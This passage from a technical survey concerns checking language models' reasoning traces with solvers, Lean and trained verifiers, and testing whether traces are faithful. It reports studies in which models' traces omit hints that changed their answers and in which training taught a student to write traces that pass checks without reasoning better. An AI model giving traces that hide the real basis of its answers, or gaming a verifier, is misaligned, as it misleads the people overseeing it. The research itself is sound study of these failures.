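| 9B | 94.8% → 97.7% | 85.8% → 93.4% | 26.0% → 14.4% | 22.7% → 40.0% |
| 27B | 99.1% → 99.5% | 97.7% → 98.6% | 16.9% → 5.5% | 25.0% → 49.1% |

The smallest model gained the most, and much of its gain was in consistency. Both the steps and the answers in the training traces mattered. On five harder benchmarks, a 4B model trained only on final answers got all four attempts right on 12.6% of questions, compared with 40.9% for one trained on full traces.

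The last column matters because the model chooses the solver query. "Unsat" can prove that a conclusion follows, while "sat" shows only that an answer is compatible with the premises. Compatibility is enough for a puzzle that asks for any arrangement that fits the clues, but not for a question about what must be true. The problem is still in English, so a Sequent-Prover model can misread "from each box" just as a separate translator can.

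### What a pass guarantees

If the solver works correctly, a pass establishes that the formula for the step follows logically from the formulas for the premises and earlier steps. This makes the written step valid only if the formulas mean the same as the sentences and the premises come from the problem or are safe to assume. For a whole trace, the checker must also have tested every step the answer depends on, and the last step must answer the question.

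In an example from Feng and colleagues, the formula is weaker than the sentence it represents. The last step of a trace concludes that a mouse visits a rabbit because the mouse is big and big things visit the rabbit. The translator turned this into the conditional "if the mouse is big and all big things visit the rabbit, then the mouse visits the rabbit." That formula is true whether or not the mouse is big, so Z3 would accept it without any premises. The test therefore did not establish that the mouse visits the rabbit, although that conclusion was correct.

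Programs also differ in how they treat steps they can't check. VeriCoT fails the whole trace if it can't translate one step. The checker in *LLMSR@XLLM25* (Chen, Cao and Pan, 2025), which was used on traces by Llama-3-8B, instead counts a step as correct if it reaches no verdict. Its solver succeeded only about 72% of the time, so a large share of the steps may have passed without a test. A pass rate therefore means little unless it is reported with the share of steps the checker could decide.

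### How often translation fails

Some translation failures are obvious because the solver receives nothing it can use. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* compared several systems on 1,689 decisions about whether an answer complied with a written policy. Logic-LM, an earlier system that combines a language model with solvers, failed to formalize the content in 1,149 cases (68%), and a similar system called LINC failed in 696 (41%). The paper's own system failed in at most 9, so most such failures are avoidable.

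A formula that runs but has the wrong meaning is much harder to detect. Ganguly and colleagues note that most problems come without a correct formalization to compare against. Even when one is available, no program can decide in every case whether two first-order formulas are equivalent. Zhong and colleagues asked a language model to rate translations from 1 to 10. The average rating was 7.72 when the checker's verdict was right and 7.55 when it was wrong, a difference too small to identify bad translations.

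Such errors make it hard to interpret the rate at which steps fail. *Pushing the Boundaries of Natural Reasoning* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that formal checks disproved 39.3% of the steps in traces with right answers and 52.4% in traces with wrong ones. The difference suggests that the checks detect some real errors, but it doesn't establish that 39.3% of the steps in the first group were invalid, because a faulty translation can also make a sound step look false.

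Translation errors add up over a long trace, just as reasoning errors do. Even if the translator mistranslates only 2% of steps, a checker that requires every step to pass could reject many sound 50-step traces.

### Comparing independent translations

One way to catch wrong formulas is to translate the same text several times and compare the results. An and colleagues describe a commercial Amazon Web Services system that does this to check a chatbot's answers against a company's policies, though it does not examine reasoning traces. The system first turns the policy into formulas. Three language models then separately translate the question and answer, and a solver tests whether their translations are logically equivalent. In the strictest setting, the system approves an answer only if all three translations agree and the answer follows from the policy.

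| Setting | Wrong answers approved (of 558) | Right answers approved (of 1,131) |
|---|---|---|
| One translation | 27 (4.8%) | 317 (28.0%) |
| Two of three agree | 14 (2.5%) | 191 (16.9%) |
| All three agree | 10 (1.8%) | 169 (14.9%) |

Requiring all three to agree prevented 17 wrong approvals but also lost 148 right ones. The share of approved answers that were right rose only slightly, from 92.2% to 94.4%. An and colleagues argue that this is worthwhile when a wrong approval could create a legal liability and a person can review the answers that were not approved. A checker that approves only 15% of right answers would leave most of the material unexamined if it were used to measure how well a model reasons.

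Agreement also can't reveal a mistake that all the translators make. Three language models may all overlook "from each box", especially if they were trained on similar text. In this system, all three also rely on the same formalized policy, so comparing their translations doesn't check that policy for errors. In a small case study, people spent several hours correcting the formulas for an airline's refund policy. Wrong approvals fell from 2 to 0, and right approvals rose from 11 to 20 out of 44.

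### Checks before and after training

Feng and colleagues made a limited comparison of a model's reasoning before and after distillation. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 1,200 traces from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and used VeriCoT to check the student's own traces at both points. One version learned from randomly chosen traces and another only from traces that had passed VeriCoT's check. A third received further training on about 900 pairs of traces, which taught it to prefer traces that passed over traces that failed.

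| Student | BioASQ, traces that pass | BioASQ, right answers | ProofWriter, traces that pass | ProofWriter, right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before distillation | 22.8% | 77.4% | 21.8% | 47.5% |
| Random traces | 22.9% | 78.5% | 24.6% | 47.3% |
| Checked traces | 22.9% | 79.7% | 23.2% | 51.1% |
| Checked traces, then pairs | 26.8% | 79.4% | 27.8% | 51.8% |

Distillation alone barely changed the share of traces that passed. Selecting checked traces seems to have improved accuracy slightly, perhaps because those traces more often ended in correct answers. Training on pairs raised pass rates by about 4 points with almost no change in accuracy, so the student may have learned to write traces that are easier to verify without reasoning any better.

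LogicTrack provides another comparison, although Hu and colleagues do not present it as one. They trained three models on about 6,000 traces. Some traces contained only verified steps, and others contained a rejected step, a special marker and then the correction. The table averages the results over seven of the eight benchmarks, leaving out the science questions in QASC because the untrained Qwen model answered them without writing any steps.

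| Model | Right answers, before → after | Unverified steps, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.6% → 68.5% | 41.1% → 43.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.3% → 72.5% | 43.8% → 46.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 49.2% → 63.6% | 35.3% → 46.6% |

All three models answered more accurately after training, but a larger share of their steps failed the check. In the medical audit, answers also improved as steps got worse. The cause could be different here, because the models had learned from traces with deliberate wrong turns and may have reproduced them. Hu and colleagues say the training improved step quality because their measure, which multiplies correctness by the share of verified steps, went up, but that measure can rise just because more answers are right.

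### An experiment for quantized and pruned models

None of these seven papers appears to test a quantized or pruned model. The necessary experiment is fairly simple. Researchers would give the original and compressed models the same questions and check both sets of traces with the same program. They would formalize each problem once, before reading any trace, and use those formulas for both models. The translator would not know which model wrote each trace.

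Two traces from the same model also differ, so the researchers would need a second, separately sampled set of traces from the original model to show how much the verdicts vary without compression. They should report contradicted, unsupported and untranslatable steps separately, because a quantized model that writes "maybe" and "alternatively" more often could produce more untranslatable steps without making more mistakes. The model could also repeat easy steps that pass, which would lower its error rate per step, so the number of errors per trace matters too.

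The format of the traces could distort the comparison. LogicTrack and VeryTrace both require the model to lay out its steps in a prescribed way, and pruning can change how a model formats its output even when it can still solve the problem. Splitting freely written traces into steps afterwards avoids this problem but makes translation harder. In either case, the translator may make more mistakes on one model's writing than on the other's, so people would have to check a sample of formulas from both models, and the researchers would have to correct the pass rates for any difference in translation errors.

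The experiment would need hundreds of questions. Suppose each model writes one trace per question, and the two models' traces, each judged as a whole, get different verdicts on a quarter of the questions. With 500 questions, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in pass rates would be about ±4 percentage points. With the 30 problems of a single AIME year, it would be about ±18 points, and the experiment could detect only the most severe damage.

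## Checking steps with proof assistants and trained verifiers

A solver such as Z3 has to find a proof itself and returns "unknown" when it fails. A proof assistant instead checks a proof supplied by a person, a search program or a language model. The supplier can be unreliable because the proof assistant rejects bad proofs. But many steps are hard to translate into any formal language. For those, developers train a verifier, a model that learns to judge steps from labeled examples but gives no formal guarantee.

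### What Lean adds to a solver

Lean is the proof assistant that most current AI research uses. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) traces its design to the LCF systems from Stanford and Edinburgh, which used a small logical kernel to check every step. Everything outside the kernel only helps to build proofs, so a bug there may block a valid proof but can't make a correct kernel accept an invalid one. Lean users share mathlib, a large library of definitions and theorems.

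Lean can also prove claims that solvers handle poorly. Z3 accepts formulas that begin "for every n", but it often can't decide them, and it doesn't normally do induction on its own. For example, the first n odd numbers add up to n². Arithmetic is enough to check this for n = 50, but a proof for every n needs induction. The claim holds for n = 1, and if it holds for n, adding the next odd number, 2n + 1, to n² gives (n + 1)².

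In the pens problem, a shop has three boxes of 12 pens and sells 7 from each box. In Lean, the step "15 pens are left" could look like this:

```lean
theorem pens_left (total remaining : ℤ)
    (h₁ : total = 3 * 12)
    (h₂ : remaining = total - 3 * 7) :
    remaining = 15 := by
  omega
```

The first line declares two whole numbers. The premises are h₁ and h₂, and the claim follows the last colon. "omega" calls a tactic, a small program that builds a proof, for whole-number arithmetic. If the claim were "remaining = 29", omega would fail.

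*Typed Chain-of-Thought* (Perrier, 2025) explains the principle behind this, the Curry–Howard correspondence. A claim is a type, like "whole number" in a programming language, and a proof is a program of that type. The proof above is a program that takes two numbers, along with evidence for h₁ and h₂, and returns evidence that 15 pens are left. Checking the proof means checking that the program has the claim as its type.

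Longer proofs use a series of tactics, each changing the list of remaining goals, until no goals are left. *Expected Value Alignment for Generative Reward Modeling in Formal Mathematics Verification* (2026) notes that a step can be true on its own but unusable for the current goal, for example because it proves a statement of a different type.

A step can also pass in Lean without being proved or correctly translated. The word "sorry" stands in for a missing proof, and Lean reports it with a warning rather than an error, so a checker that looks only for errors will accept it. Choosing the wrong type can cause translation errors. If the theorem above used natural numbers (ℕ) instead of integers (ℤ), Lean would evaluate 3 − 5 as 0.

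### Safe: one theorem per step

*Safe* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) uses Lean to check informal solutions one step at a time. GPT-4o reads the problem and the solution so far, then writes a theorem whose proof would establish the latest step. DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, a 7-billion-parameter model, tries up to 16 times to prove the theorem, and Lean checks each attempt. Each step has one of four outcomes: it needs no check, GPT-4o could not formalize it, the prover succeeded, or the prover failed.

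In a test on 43,652 steps generated by Llama 3.1, GPT-4o produced valid Lean statements for 30,809 (71%), and the prover proved 25,017 of those (57% of all steps). But a valid statement can have the wrong meaning, and GPT-4o-mini rated 18.6% of the statements as poor matches for their steps.

A failed proof is also weak evidence that a step is wrong, since the translation may be bad or the proof too hard for the prover. Of the steps with a proof, 56.7% came from solutions with right answers, compared with 40.4% of the steps whose proof failed. Liu and colleagues therefore train a tiny neural network to score the whole solution from its sequence of states, rather than rejecting a solution because one proof failed. They then combine that score with one from a process reward model, a network trained to score steps directly.

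The scores were tested by having a model write five solutions to each MATH-500 problem and selecting the one with the highest score. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model that wrote the solutions | One solution | Lean states only | Best process reward model only | Safe (both kinds of score) | Any of the five right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 26.1 | 33.0 | 34.7 | 36.3 | 48.9 |
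| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 40.8 | 48.2 | 49.7 | 52.4 | 62.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.1 | 55.1 | 58.1 | 60.0 | 70.8 |
| GPT-4o | 76.9 | 78.9 | 79.8 | 80.4 | 87.8 |

The Lean states alone help to choose between solutions, although the process reward model alone does slightly better. Using both scores 0.6 to 2.7 points higher than the better of the two. Part of that gain could come from combining any two scores. When the researchers paired process reward models with models that score whole solutions, the best pair scored 0.4 to 2.3 points below Safe, or about 2 to 12 problems out of 500. Safe also needs roughly four to eight times as many model calls as a process reward model.

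### Solutions as typed programs

Perrier applies the same correspondence with a much simpler type system and without Lean. GPT-5 writes its solution to a GSM8K problem as a small program in which each number has a unit, such as dollars or a count. The checker rejects operations such as adding dollars to a count and requires a path of typed operations from the numbers in the problem to the answer. Under the more lenient of two settings, 87.2% of accepted solutions had the right answer, compared with 40.9% of rejected ones.

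The headline comparison is less informative because the baseline had GPT-5 give answers without written steps. Accuracy on 199 questions was 69.8% with typed programs and 19.6% for this baseline. A fairer baseline would let GPT-5 write steps but skip the type check. Type checking also can't catch every error. For example, "36 pens − 7 pens = 29 pens" has consistent units but is the wrong subtraction for the pens problem.

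### When "false" means two different things

A checker can also disagree with correct reasoning because the two use different logics. Bao, Fu and Witbrock (2025) found this in *Conflict-Aware Fusion* when they translated 187 questions from their benchmark of facts and if-then rules into Lean. Lean accepted a proof for 104 of the 105 claims the benchmark labels true (99.0%), but a proof of the negation for only 30 of the 82 labeled false (36.6%).

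The benchmark uses a closed-world rule, under which any claim that does not follow from the premises is false. For example, if the only premise is that all bakers rise early, the benchmark labels "Ann rises early" false. Lean uses classical logic, so it can prove neither that claim nor its negation from the premise. When the researchers deleted a rule that the derivation needed, Lean accepted no refutation of any of the 20 claims labeled false.

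Another group of 30 questions had contradictory premises, and Lean accepted refutations for 18 of them. Anything can be proved from contradictory premises, so these refutations provide little evidence about whether the claims are true. For the other 12, the program probably failed to find the available proof.

Overall, Lean and the labels agreed on 71.7% of the questions, and 52 of the 53 disagreements concern claims labeled false. The agreement rate is therefore not a measure of reasoning quality, and it doesn't show that more than a quarter of the labels were wrong. Using it to measure reasoning quality could also distort a comparison between an original and a compressed model. If compression made a model write "false, because nothing supports it" more often, its rate of failed checks would rise even if every such conclusion was right under the rules of the task. Bao and colleagues avoid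 the problem by using Lean only for claims labeled true and a simple rule-chaining program for the rest.

### Proving a theorem and translating a proof

In 2025, Harmonic's Aristotle and ByteDance's Seed-Prover, two AI systems that write proofs in Lean, each produced formal proofs for five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. Papers from 2025 often treat formal proof as beyond the reach of language models. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2025) calls the models of the time "simply not good enough to solve complex problems in a formal way", which stopped being true of the strongest systems that same year.

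Checking a trace requires a different skill from proving a theorem. A prover can find any proof, but a model that translates a written argument into Lean must reproduce that argument, including its mistakes. Gui, Yang and Shi (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4*, tested this by planting errors in written proofs. For example, if a proof went from 2x + 3 = 17 to 2x = 14, they might change the 14 to 16. A faithful translation would keep 2x = 16, and Lean could then expose the error. They also reversed symbols, such as ≤ to ≥, and deleted the justification for a step while keeping its conclusion.

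The table shows the percentage of translations that restored the original content, excluding those in which the edited part could not be identified. The proofs come from miniF2F, a set of competition and course problems. ProofBridge and ProofFlow are specialized for translating proofs.

| Model | Number changed | Symbol reversed | Justification deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 95.9 | 91.7 | 78.6 |
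| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 91.7 | 92.1 | 75.0 |
| ProofFlow | 67.4 | 73.0 | 71.4 |
| ProofBridge | 60.6 | 55.1 | 86.4 |

Every model usually repaired the proof without noting the change. If a compressed model wrote "4 × 6 = 26" and the translator changed 26 to 24, Lean would accept the step and the results would not show the error. A translator that is better at math is not necessarily more faithful, since it can more easily supply the correct value.

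Restoring a deleted justification is less serious for some purposes, because a prover that fills the gap has shown that the step is valid. But the trace still lacks the argument, which matters if the reader wants to know whether the model could supply it.

Gui and colleagues asked for Lean code that compiles, which may have encouraged the models to repair errors in the proofs. Instructions to preserve errors, or newer models, might reduce these repairs. But the models often mistranslated even unaltered proofs. On its first attempt, Gemini 3.1 Pro translated 26.4% of the MATH-500 solutions fully correctly, and rewording the solutions lowered this by about 2 to 3 percentage points. Safe has a simpler translation task because it translates only the claim of each step and leaves the proof to the prover, but GPT-4o could still correct a wrong number in the claim.

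### How trained verifiers learn

Process reward models read ordinary text, so they avoid translation altogether. Developers show the network a problem and the steps so far, along with a label y for the latest step, which is 1 for good and 0 for bad. The network outputs a score r between 0 and 1, and training typically minimizes

L = −[y · log r + (1 − y) · log(1 − r)]

People can label the steps of a solution, and Lightman and colleagues collected about 800,000 such labels on 75,000 solutions. A cheaper method has a model continue from each step several times and labels the step with the share of continuations that reach the right answer.

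The two methods measure different things. A strong model may often correct a false step such as "4 × 6 = 26" and still reach the right answer, so the step gets a high score, while a valid step that leads nowhere gets a low one. Liu and colleagues call these scores prospective, because they predict how the solution will end, and call Lean's results retrospective. A prospective score is useful for choosing among solutions, but a low one does not mean that a step is invalid.

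Fang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Graph of Verification*, object that trained verifiers need many labels and may not keep up with new models. In their method, which requires no training, a general language model checks each part of an argument after the parts it depends on, and stops at the first error. A part can be a single calculation in a formal argument or a whole paragraph in a loose one. This avoids the need for labels, but the verdicts still come from a language model, and the judges in the medical audit differed widely on how many steps were wrong.

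### How many labeled traces a verifier needs

Balcan and colleagues calculate how many examples are enough to learn a good verifier. They assume that the learner chooses from a set H of candidate verifiers and that one candidate is always right. In the simplest version, the learner sees m random traces, each labeled with its first wrong step or as correct, and picks any candidate that agrees with all the labels. With probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen verifier errs on at most a share ε of new traces if

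m ≥ (1/ε) · [ln |H| + ln(1/δ)]

A candidate that is wrong on more than a fraction ε of traces agrees with all m labels with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is less than e^(−εm). The probability that any of the |H| candidates has such a high error rate and still agrees with every label is therefore at most |H| · e^(−εm). Setting this bound equal to δ gives the formula.

With ε = 1% and δ = 5%, about 1,700 traces are enough for a million candidates, and only about 3,100 for a trillion. If H is infinite, the VC dimension replaces ln |H|. The VC dimension is the largest number of examples that the candidates can label in every possible way. In that case, the number of traces needed also grows with the logarithm of the trace length. For a network with billions of weights, the VC dimension is so large that the formula gives no practical guarantee, although such networks often learn from far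 fewer examples than the formula requires.

This result covers only new traces from the same source as the training traces. A model that revises its solution after a rejection produces traces from a different source, and if it keeps revising, it may find a wrong step that the verifier accepts. Balcan and colleagues therefore also study a stronger goal, a verifier that, for most problems, rejects every faulty trace regardless of its source.

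The same number of examples is enough for this goal if each training problem comes with all its correct traces and the set of possible steps is finite. Every faulty trace has a first step where it differs from all the correct ones, so the learner can generate every such step as a negative example. However, the verifier learns to treat only the supplied traces as correct, so it may reject a valid solution that was left out.

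Most problems have too many correct solutions to list, so a learner may see only one random correct trace per problem. It can still avoid accepting faulty traces by accepting a trace only when every remaining candidate verifier accepts it, because one of those candidates is always correct. But this method can need a number of examples proportional to |H| rather than log |H|.

No method avoids this for every H. Suppose all possible traces fall into a million equal groups, exactly one of which is faulty, and each candidate rejects a different group. A correct example rules out only its own group as the faulty one, so after 250,000 examples, at least 750,000 groups remain unseen. A verifier that accepts half of all correct traces must accept at least about a third of the unseen groups, so it has at least about a one-third chance of accepting the faulty one.

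Additional assumptions can remove the difficulty. If each candidate allows some subset of n inference rules, there are 2ⁿ candidates, but the number of examples needed grows only in proportion to n, because each example reveals which rules are allowed.

### Allowing a few wrong steps through

*Verify to Amplify*, a follow-up by Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026), drops the assumption that traces come from a fixed source. The traces can arrive in any order and can depend on the verifier's earlier verdicts. After each verdict, the verifier receives the correct label and updates. It can err by accepting a wrong step (a soundness mistake) or by rejecting a right one (a completeness mistake). The paper works out the fewest total mistakes the verifier can make if at most k of them may be soundness mistakes. The table applies the paper's upper bound to a million candidates.

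| Wrong steps it may accept | Most mistakes it need ever make |
|---|---|
| 0 | 999,999 |
| 1 | 1,413 |
| 2 | 181 |
| 18 or more | 19 |

Perfect soundness can be extremely hard to achieve, but accepting even one wrong step during learning can remove most of the difficulty. The figures are for the worst case, and many sets of candidates are easier.

A verifier that rarely accepts wrong steps can make a weak model much more reliable. If a model gets each of 20 steps right half the time, it completes the whole solution about once in a million attempts. With a perfect verifier and up to ten tries per step, it succeeds 98% of the time. This requires that the model can always produce some correct next step. The verifier must also check for progress as well as validity, because a model could otherwise pass by writing true but useless steps.

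The verifier should learn from the traces that its own verdicts produce. Balcan and colleagues construct a case in which a verifier trained only on recorded exchanges between the model and an expert accepts far more wrong steps. It rejects a correct early step that the expert would have accepted, so the model tries something else, which leads to a kind of error that almost never occurs in the recordings.

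### New errors after compression

Compression also changes the source of the traces. Suppose a verifier errs on a share ε of the original model's traces. The traces it misjudges form a fixed set, so the bound from total variation applies to them:

error on the compressed model's traces ≤ ε + TV(P, Q)

Here P and Q are the two models' distributions over whole traces. For traces thousands of tokens long, TV(P, Q) is probably close to 1, so the bound guarantees nothing. The verifier may still work well, but only testing can show whether it does.

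*Safe* offers indirect evidence that verifiers transfer between models. One process reward model in its comparison appears, from its name, to have been trained on a DeepSeek model's solutions. When this verifier chose among five solutions to each MATH-500 problem, accuracy rose by 3.6 points for DeepSeek-Math. It also rose for the other models, by 3.5 points for Llama-3-8B, 2.6 for Llama-3.1-8B and 1.8 for GPT-4o. But these were separate models at full precision, and the test measured how well the verifier chose answers, not how many wrong steps it missed.

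That number matters when comparing a compressed model with its original. Suppose the original writes 100 wrong steps in every 1,000 and the verifier catches 80. The compressed model writes 150, but many are of an unfamiliar kind, such as copying errors made while repeatedly checking its work, and the verifier catches only half. It flags 75 steps, compared with 80 for the original, so the compressed model appears slightly better even though it makes 50% more errors. To rule this out, researchers would have to label a sample of both models' steps by hand, including steps the verifier accepted, and estimate the verifier's rates of missed errors and false alarms separately for each model.

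## Whether the written trace produced the answer

Even a perfect verifier would check only the text. A model can write valid steps for the baker's problem and still recall the answer from memory.

Some direct evidence suggests that models settle on a choice before they write about it. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied how reasoning models decide whether to call an external tool. A probe, a small classifier that reads the network's activations, could predict the decision with high confidence, in some cases before the model had written any of its trace. The researchers then shifted the activations along the direction that encodes the decision, which reversed it in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and benchmark. The trace often justified the new decision.

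Most tests of faithfulness change the trace or the question and observe the answer.

### Cutting the trace short

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested a 175-billion-parameter chat model, whose traces averaged four sentences, on eight multiple-choice benchmarks. They cut each trace off before the first sentence and after each one, and had the model answer from what was left. If the model gives the same answer from a shortened trace as from the full one, the missing sentences probably did not produce that answer.

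The trace changed the answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra problems, but less than 10% on three sets of school science questions.

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, repeated the forced-answer test on DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B and added two other methods. They trained a probe to predict the final answer from the model's activations up to a given point in the trace, and had another language model read the partial trace and report whether it indicated an answer. On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers often matched the final answer from the start, long before the model reading the trace could identify it. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually, which suggests that the models needed the trace to answer the harder questions. The difference between the two benchmarks was much clearer for R1 than for GPT-OSS.

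When Boppana and colleagues stopped each of R1's MMLU traces as soon as the probe's confidence reached 95%, they kept 97% of the accuracy and used 68% fewer tokens.

If a model gives the same answer when its trace is cut short, the remaining steps may still have contributed, because the model may have guessed correctly and then used them to check the guess. A changed answer is also ambiguous, because a model trained to finish its traces may answer badly when one is cut off.

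### Inserting a mistake

Lanham and colleagues also replaced one sentence of the trace with a faulty version and let the model continue. In one problem, 30% of a population own a television, and 24% of those own at least four. The correct trace multiplies the two and gets 7.2%. After the researchers changed 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which was not one of the answer options, and chose 4.67%.

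The table shows the share of answers that changed, averaged over all the positions where the researchers cut the trace or inserted a mistake.

| Benchmark | Trace cut short | Mistake inserted | Accuracy without trace | Accuracy with trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
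| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

On LogiQA, the traces often changed the answer but barely improved accuracy, so a trace can influence the answer without helping.

If researchers insert a mistake into a reasoning step and the answer changes to match it, the model used the text. If the answer stays the same, the model may have ignored the step, or it may have corrected the mistake without saying so. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports that individual steps were necessary less than 18% of the time for the answers of recent general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, while o4-mini and R1 depended on them much more. The tasks were sentiment classification and grade-school math problems (GSM8K), which such strong models may be able to solve without any steps.

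To compare models of different sizes, Lanham and colleagues used a simpler measure, how often a model gives the same answer with and without a trace. On seven of the eight benchmarks, the model with 13 billion weights changed its answer more often than the model with 175 billion. They concluded that larger models tend to produce less faithful reasoning.

Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, found that weak models often pick the same letter whatever the question, which inflates the share of answers that match with and without a trace. They corrected for this by dividing that share by the share of questions on which the model, answering without a trace, picks the same letter after the options are shuffled. The corrected measure correlated strongly with accuracy (R² = 0.74), so it may mostly indicate how capable a model is. A model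 that is right 90% of the time both with and without a trace must give the same answer to at least 80% of the questions, however faithful its traces are.

### Planting a hint

Another test gives the model a reason for its answer that the researchers know about, and checks whether the trace mentions it. Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, applied it to 12 open-weight reasoning models in four steps:

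1. The model answers a multiple-choice question.
2. It answers the same question with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as "A Stanford professor believes the answer is B".
3. If the model switches to that option, the hint counts as having influenced it.
4. For these cases, another language model judges whether the trace acknowledges relying on the hint.

The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the judge found an acknowledgement of the hint in 69.7% of the corresponding traces. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and had little to do with model size. It was 79.4% when the hint was presented as coming from a stolen answer key, but only 35.5% when it was presented as the model's own earlier choice.

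These percentages depend heavily on the judge and the wording of the hints. A second method, which searched for keywords and sent unclear cases to three other models, gave 82.6% overall. For the professor hint, it gave 97.3%, compared with the main judge's 53.9%. Young's rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, while *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) reported 39% using less explicit hints.

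A trace that leaves out a hint that changed the answer is at least incomplete. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that incomplete does not mean unfaithful, because a short text cannot list everything that affected the answer. They tested whether traces that omit the hint still carry its effect. Let q be the question and q′ the question with the hint, C and C′ the traces the model writes for each, and p the probability of the hinted answer:

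direct effect = average of p(q′, C) − p(q, C)

indirect effect = average of p(q, C′) − p(q, C)

The indirect effect measures how the answer changes when the model receives the question without the hint, together with the trace it wrote when the hint was present. With the professor hint, this effect was above zero for all three small chat models on every dataset. The hint therefore changed the argument in the trace, which then changed the answer. Results for Qwen3-32B, a larger reasoning model, were less consistent, and the effect was negative when the hint was hidden in metadata.

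A trace that omits the hint can still help produce the answer, but a reader would not learn from it that the hint was the reason for the argument. The hint test is meant to detect this omission. A model can also mention every hint and still leave out other influences that nobody planted.

### Do distilled students depend more on their traces?

In *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) compared the answers models gave before and after writing a trace. They used nine multiple-choice tests, mostly of common sense, reading and logic. The accuracy columns below show the models' mean scores across the nine tests.

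| Models | Answers that changed | Accuracy without trace | Accuracy with trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three R1 students | 65% | 34% | 64% |
| Three chat models | 25% | 57% | 58% |
| QwQ-32B and Qwen3-32B | 24% | 64% | 77% |

Lewis-Lim and colleagues conclude that distilled models rely heavily on their traces, but many of the models' first answers, given without a trace, were no better than guesses. On CommonsenseQA, which has five options, all three distilled models scored 19% or 20% without a trace. A model that guesses among five options and then works out the answer will change its guess about 80% of the time, so the 65% figure partly reflects how bad the first answers were.

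Those first answers may also understate the knowledge stored in the students. Without a trace, the 32B student scored 19% on CommonsenseQA but 86% on reading comprehension from a law school admission test. QwQ-32B scored 84% on CommonsenseQA without a trace. With a trace, the two models scored 86% and 87%. The student probably contained the knowledge but answered badly when forced to skip the trace it was trained to write. Boppana and colleagues found a similar gap on MMLU, where the R1 students' forced answers lagged behind what a probe could read from their activations.

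The probe results are better evidence because they don't require the student to answer early. R1's final answer was readable almost from the start of the trace. For the 1.5B student, the probe's accuracy was close to chance at first and rose mainly in the second half, with the 7B, 14B and 32B students in between. This suggests that the students depend more on their traces than R1 does. But R1 is at least 20 times larger than any of them, and a model with less stored knowledge has more to work out. Neither study shows that distillation itself causes the dependence.

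Greater dependence also doesn't make the traces more likely to include what influenced them. Lewis-Lim and colleagues ran the hint test on two of the datasets and corrected for answers that changed by chance. The table shows how often the model cited the hint as a reason in its trace.

| Models | Professor hint | Metadata hint |
|---|---|---|
| R1 students, 7B and 8B | 34–51% | 0–7% |
| R1 student, 32B | 33–43% | 17–41% |
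| QwQ-32B and Qwen3-32B | 40–42% | 33–72% |
| Chat models | 1–11% | 0–1% |

The two small students almost never mentioned the metadata hint, but their confidence in the hinted answer often rose as they wrote. The trace therefore seems to have led them to that answer while omitting its source. In the two reasoning models, confidence in the hinted answer was usually high before the trace began, even when the trace later mentioned the hint.

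### Better answers that depend less on the evidence

The R1 comparison includes no measurements from before distillation. In *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured a student before and after on-policy distillation, in which the teacher scores text the student wrote. They tested whether the student's answers depend on the document it is supposed to use.

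The student, Qwen3-4B, answered questions about scientific papers from a dataset called QASPER. For each test question, the researchers made a second version of the paper in which one fact was different, for example "2.4 points" instead of "4.2 points", and updated every passage that depended on it. The question stayed the same, but the right answer changed. They measured three things:

- **Original accuracy** is the share of right answers with the original paper.
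- **Counterfactual accuracy** is the share of right answers with the edited paper.
- **Bypass** is how often the student keeps its old answer with the edited paper, among questions it answered correctly with the original.

| Training | Original accuracy | Counterfactual accuracy | Bypass |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0% | 44.5% | 20.1% |
| Right answers only | 50.2% | 43.8% | 23.7% |
| Teacher's traces with right answers | 51.4% | 42.3% | 29.6% |
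| On-policy distillation | 52.4% | 39.2% | 35.8% |
| On-policy distillation with paired papers | 51.9% | 42.7% | 25.9% |

On-policy distillation raised original accuracy by 3.4 points and lowered counterfactual accuracy by 5.3. The bypass rates cover slightly different questions, because each version of the student answered a different set correctly. Over all questions, the share on which the student was right and then kept its old answer still rose from about 10% to 19%. On a second dataset, PeerQA, original accuracy rose by 2.1 points and counterfactual accuracy fell by 2.6.

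The distilled student kept almost all of its gain when the researchers only reworded the relevant passage, so it was not simply more sensitive to edits. When they deleted the passage, the student correctly declined to answer 14.4% of the time, down from 22.0% before distillation. The share of its claims that the paper supported also fell, from 69.8% to 57.0%.

Distillation seems to have made the student rely more on answers it already favored. Xu and colleagues sorted the questions by how strongly the original student had favored the right answer without seeing the paper. Distillation raised bypass by 5 points in the quarter of questions where that preference was weakest and by 20 points in the quarter where it was strongest.

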